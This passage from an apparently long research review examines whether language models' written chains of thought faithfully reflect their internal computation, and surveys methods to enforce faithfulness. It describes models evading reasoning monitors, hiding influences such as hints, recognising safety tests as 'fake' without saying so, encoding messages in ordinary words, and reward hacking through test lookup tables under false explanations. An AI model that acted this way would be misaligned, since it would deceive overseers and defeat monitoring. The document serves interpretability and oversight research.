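| All that the answer would depend on | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The computation at a stated level | Passes for "copied the unrepeated name" | Passes only for "added the numbers" | Passes on the swaps tried, for "city, state, capital" | Passes if the answer used the text | Passes only if the level ignores hints |
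| Behaviour on altered inputs | Passes if new names give the expected answer | Passes where the sums are right | Passes if other cities work too | Passes if altered questions work too | Fails if testers vary the hint |

The standards agree most about Claude's explanation of 36 + 59. It fails nearly every standard that concerns internals, because it describes carrying a 1 and researchers found no pathway that does this. Barez and colleagues class this case as a latent shortcut, which they say makes a chain of thought "lossy, not false". That description fits the Dallas example, where the text reports one real route and leaves out another, but not the addition example, where the text leaves out the real routes and describes a different one.

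The backup heads cause disagreement only about whether an account has to mention them, and this largely disappears if the account describes what the heads do rather than which heads do it. Most of the backups also copy "Mary", so "the model copied the name that occurs only once" would often remain true after a researcher removed the name movers. Redundancy is a problem for written reasoning mainly when the other route would need a different description, as with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which a sentence about Texas doesn't describe.

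A deletion test can't provide the facts needed to judge the written reasoning on the easy question. Such cases are probably common, since Lanham and colleagues found that, at any given model size, answers to sums of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers depended less on the written reasoning when the sum was easier. They also note that reasoning can be faithful even if the model had already computed its answer. If the internal computation had gone through the same steps, the text would describe it correctly without having influenced it. Barez and colleagues would still reject such a text because it didn't affect the conclusion.

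Tests of faithfulness conflict most sharply when they involve hidden hints. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains that had failed a test for mentioning the hint and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer then changed, they counted the chain as faithful on this second test. They argue that a chain can therefore be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is true if faithfulness means that the text helped produce the answer. But such a chain can still leave out why it reached one conclusion and not another, so passing the second test doesn't cancel the first failure.

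### What the model can put into words

It may seem unfair to fault an account for leaving out something the model had no way to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a way to find out what a model could report. They looked inside Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, for representations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

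$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The fraction measures how a small change to the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final stream at the same or a later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to pick out concepts that the model can generally mention, rather than ones that happen to affect the next word in a single context. Multiplying this average, $J_\ell$, by the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction in the stream for each token. They call the combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, the J-space.

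The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but it has a large effect on two-step reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" there without writing it. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

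They then split each bridge entity's representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the success rate fell to 6%. The outside part therefore seems to work mostly by changing the J-space later. This is encouraging for written reasoning because it suggests that a model can often report the middle step of a two-step question.

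Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answer to "French" when they asked which language the passage was in, and to "Victor Hugo" when they asked for a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was about equally likely to be active in all these tasks, so a concept can be available for the model to report without having influenced what the model is doing.

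Asking a question can also make information reportable. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it used the number of characters to break the lines in roughly the right place. But that number appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked for it. So a model's ability to explain what it has just done doesn't prove that the information was reportable when it acted.

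Arithmetic shows how such a standard might work. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in the J-space in that order. We could reasonably expect a written account to include 21 and 42. It is much less clear that the model could report how it added 4 and 17. Swaps of small numbers often failed, either because the model handles these numbers outside the J-space or because the method uses the wrong directions for them. The method may also miss concepts that take several tokens to name, since each direction belongs to a single token. The model may therefore be able to report things that the method doesn't find.

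If an account only had to cover what the model can put into words, it could leave out any influence that works automatically. A bias of this kind could change decisions without appearing in the J-space, and omitting it would mislead the reader just as much as omitting one the model could report. Reportability is more useful for explaining why an account is incomplete. In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model recognised the test, even when its output didn't mention this. The model probably could have reported what it left out. When a cause never enters the J-space, asking for a more candid explanation may not help, and researchers would have to look for the cause by other means.

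### Which standard suits which purpose

Someone debugging a wrong answer first needs to know which pathways the model used in that run. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the text would look for a fault in detection and miss the one in classification. An accurate account of one pathway might not help either, because it could describe a part that worked. After finding the fault, the engineers also need to know about backup pathways, because changing one pathway may leave another that gives the same wrong answer, much as a model can keep naming the old prime minister's wife after researchers have edited the fact about who holds the office.

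The most direct way to predict what a model will do with new inputs is to test the written account on altered inputs. Tests can cover only a sample, so an account of the mechanism helps with untested inputs. If a model relies partly on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, its success there is a poor guide to how it will handle a small town that rarely appears in text alongside its state capital. For prediction, an account therefore needs to cover the routes the model would use for different prompts. It can usually omit heads that matter only after a researcher has removed other heads, because no user's prompt removes heads.

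Detecting a hidden influence requires comparing the written reasoning with every pathway that operated in the run, in enough detail to show the influence. Checking only the largest contribution could miss a smaller one that decided a close choice. An account that describes one real pathway can be enough to raise an alarm, but it isn't enough to clear the model. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can act on that sentence even if the rest of the account is incomplete. But the monitor can conclude little from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, unless it has evidence that the model reliably reports such influences.

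That evidence is hard to get from one kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that used only harmful hints would have made the model's written reasoning look nearly complete. Young's two classification methods often disagreed about whether a text acknowledged a hint, so any report that a model disclosed an influence should also specify what counted as disclosure.

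## Can written reasoning be made the only route to the answer?

Standards of faithfulness conflict most when a model has a route to its answer that isn't in its written reasoning. Developers could avoid much of this conflict by closing that route. If a model could reach "Austin" only through the words it had written about Texas, nobody would have to decide how much a direct association between Dallas and Austin mattered.

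Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw the situation as a diagram with a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$:

$$P \to C \to A \qquad \text{and} \qquad P \to A.$$

The direct arrow from $P$ to $A$ represents everything that bypasses the written reasoning, such as a memorised answer, an internal calculation or an unmentioned hint. Some problems are so hard that this arrow is nearly useless. Developers can also remove it by hiding the question when the model answers, or weaken it through training.

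### Problems too hard to solve without writing

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that serves as computation from reasoning that only rationalises an answer. For example, a model is using its text to compute if it can't add fifteen numbers without writing down running totals, but it is rationalising if it remembers a capital city and then writes three sentences of justification. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) similarly separates the necessity to reason in writing from the propensity to do so.

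In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. A long enough series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

Emmons and colleagues gave models tasks that they could do well only with written reasoning, and tested whether the models could do these tasks well while evading a monitor that read the reasoning. The models struggled to do both.

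However, even when a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model may still do part of the work in its activations, and the text may omit that part. A problem can also be hard to calculate but easy to answer if the prompt contains a hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate cos(23423), so it worked backwards from the answer the user had suggested. Korbak and colleagues add that a model could write harmless-looking reasoning about a hard task while the incriminating part stayed in its activations. They also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

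### How much a model can do between tokens

How hard a problem has to be depends on how much computation fits between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this as the longest series of dependent operations between two readable points. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding four numbers has a depth of 2: one round adds them in pairs, and another adds the two results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate that

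$$\text{depth} \le 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. This gives 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. The limit for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 4,490. These are upper limits on what the architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less.

The depth of computation between readable points would be far greater if a model passed its internal vectors, instead of tokens, back to its lowest layer. A thousand such steps would multiply the limit by about a thousand, because none of them would produce readable text.

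The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces a whole block of text and revises it over many passes. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate text counts as readable, and 28.6 times if it doesn't.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose counting text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, if it consists only of ordinary tokens, and if developers haven't repurposed those tokens to carry another kind of data. Under this rule, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. The rule makes depth easy to calculate before training but, as they acknowledge, it counts text as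 readable even if later reinforcement learning makes it illegible.

They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who says the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This doesn't rule out the loop that Subramani suspects in Astra, since running as many layers as GPT-4 has twice would only double the depth.

Latent ability can also improve with almost no increase in depth. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics questions immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3". As with Gemini 3 Pro, the filler added positions but hardly any depth. Slow growth in depth is therefore weak evidence that the same problems will keep requiring written reasoning. Researchers would have to test each new model without written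 reasoning to find out which problems still require it.

### Hiding the question

A more direct method is to let a model read a question and write its reasoning, then delete the question and make the model answer from the reasoning alone. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write chains that work under this restriction. ("Markovian" here means that the answer depends only on the current state, which is the chain.) The basic reward was

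$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid C) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid C'),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the right answer after reading its own chain $C$, and $\pi'$ is the original model's probability after reading its chain $C'$. If the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, the reward would be $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Viteri and colleagues also penalised chains that the original model would have been unlikely to write, which discourages private codes.

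For comparison, they trained other models that could still see the question when they answered.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
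| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, mostly from MMLU. Some of the loss on GSM8K may be due to the training method, because a variant that left out one part of the training signal reached 62.2%.

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters and cutting off either end. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points more in the models that couldn't see the question than in those that could. This gap was almost guaranteed, because only the second group could fall back on the question, but Viteri and colleagues take it as evidence that the first group relied more on the text. The results on adding fifteen numbers are more informative. Replacing a fifth of the characters eliminated about half of the correct answers in both groups,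 so the sums were apparently hard enough that seeing the question barely helped.

A chain can restore the direct route from question to answer by repeating the question. The GSM8K problem about the melting candle is 27 words long, and the chains for that dataset could have up to 100 tokens, so a model could copy out the problem, answer from the copy and ignore the rest of the chain. Viteri and colleagues mention a stricter approach by Lyu and colleagues (2023), in which a model translates the question into code or another formal language and a computer executes it. The answer then follows from the code alone, but this works only for questions that code can express.

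Another option is to have the model break a question into simpler ones, answer each in a separate context and combine the results, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). For the Dallas question, the model might answer "Which state is Dallas in?" in one context and "What is the capital of Texas?" in another. The direct association between Dallas and Austin can't help with the second question, which doesn't mention Dallas. This method did better than ordinary chains of thought on several tests of faithfulness, but kept only some of the accuracy that written reasoning adds. The association between Dallas and Austin could still influence which simpler questions the model writes, and it can affect the result if the model sees the original question again when it combines the answers.

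### Measuring the flow through the text

Jia and colleagues leave the question in place and try to make the model rely on it less. They require a faithful chain to have three properties, which they measure in several ways. The table gives the measures they trust most.

| Property | Definition | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The text determines the answer: $H(A \mid C)$ is low | Another model's uncertainty about the answer, given the text |
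| Completeness | The prompt adds nothing relevant to what is in the text: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$ | The prompt's share of the answer's sensitivity |
| Necessity | Changing the text changes the answer | The text's share of the answer's sensitivity |

Here $H$ is uncertainty and $I$ is mutual information. To measure sensitivity, they calculate how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect the model's loss on the answer. If $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ are the totals of these effects over the tokens of the prompt, the chain and the answer, the text's share is

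$$\frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

They checked the measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on every measure in the table. But with only two models, each measure had an even chance of getting the order right by luck.

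Another measure of necessity blocks the answer's access to the chain and records how far the answer's probabilities shift. It ranked the models the wrong way round, possibly because of redundancy. If a model writes that it will follow the professor's hint and then does so, blocking the chain leaves the hint in the prompt, where it can still produce the same answer. The shift is then small even though the model used the chain and disclosed the hint. Measuring sensitivity to small changes, in turn, can miss a backup that becomes active only after a large change.

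### Training a model to use its text

Jia and colleagues then tried to strengthen the route through the text during reinforcement learning. The models wrote chains and earned rewards in the usual way, and the researchers changed only how the weights were updated afterwards. They tried four changes:

- The update mask prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt while the update is calculated.
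- The gradient mask allows this attention but blocks the learning signal that would pass through it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the chain's positions contribute directly to the weight update.
- FACT disturbs the prompt's internal vectors in a harmful direction and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

None of these changes fully closes the direct route from prompt to answer. Once deployed, the model can attend to the prompt as usual. Even during training, information from the prompt can bypass the masks through the internal vectors at the chain's positions.

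In one experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints, and its chains seldom contained the hinted number. All four changes made the number appear more often. This is weak evidence that the model was disclosing its use of the hint, because a chain that correctly solves the problem will also contain the number whenever the hint is right. Jia and colleagues then altered the hint in either the prompt or the chain and compared how much each change affected the answer. Under ordinary training, the prompt's influence increasingly dominated. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain influenced the answer about as much as the prompt did, or more.

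In another experiment, larger Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They soon passed nearly all of these, often by listing the expected outputs in a lookup table. The 4-billion-parameter model passed only about 32% of hidden tests with every training method. The chains almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary training. They often revealed it after training with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, but the gradient mask didn't help.

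In an example from Jia and colleagues, the FACT-trained model's chain of thought describes ordinary bugs and introduces a corrected version, but the code that follows is the lookup table. A monitor could catch this because the cheating code is in the text. But the explanation around the code is still false, so the answer can depend on the text even when the text misrepresents how the answer was produced.

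The last experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy when there was no hint, and the two versions followed wrong hints about equally often. The chains from CoT Gradient kept revealing the hint's influence, at a rate of about 90% on the looser of two measures, while those from ordinary training revealed it less and less. Jia and colleagues could not test the masks at this scale, because the memory and computation they require grow with the square of the text's length.

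### What the text can still leave out

Even if the text were the only route to the answer, the model might not be using its plain meaning. Greenblatt's filler numbers, for example, contain no reasoning about the problem, but removing them would lower Claude's accuracy. Hiding the question would prevent such filler from helping, because nobody can solve a problem from unrelated numbers alone.

Even with the question hidden, the written reasoning could use a code in which ordinary words carry an additional message. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can do this in principle, and expect that developers could eventually train a model to evade monitors this way. Viteri and colleagues found that the chains Llama wrote for GSM8K also helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2 predict the answers, which suggests that the chains weren't written in a private code. But a chain that states the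 answer would help any model, so this result doesn't show that the steps before the answer mattered.

The model may also solve the problem while reading it and then write steps that lead to the answer it already has. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule this out, because it only ensures that the text is sufficient for the answer. They consider it unlikely on problems the model can't solve without writing, but it could easily happen on simpler ones.

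These difficulties arise because removing the direct arrow from the prompt to the answer leaves the arrow from the prompt to the chain in place. A full pass through the network produces each written token, so the word "Austin" in a chain may still come from the direct association with Dallas. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a chain gives the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses the correct value, 13, with no written correction. Something other than the written calculation must have supplied the 13, and hiding the question at the end would not reveal what it was. Smaller written steps would help because each would require less latent computation.

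### Making the network simpler

Developers could instead make the latent computation easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They isolated circuits small enough to understand in detail for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

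This simplicity reduces capability, since sparser models of a given size performed worse. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the billions in most of the models discussed here.

A sparse network can still have two routes to an answer, and its written reasoning may describe only one of them. But researchers would have a better chance of finding both. A circuit with ten parts, for example, has only 1,024 possible combinations of parts to remove, so they could test every one.
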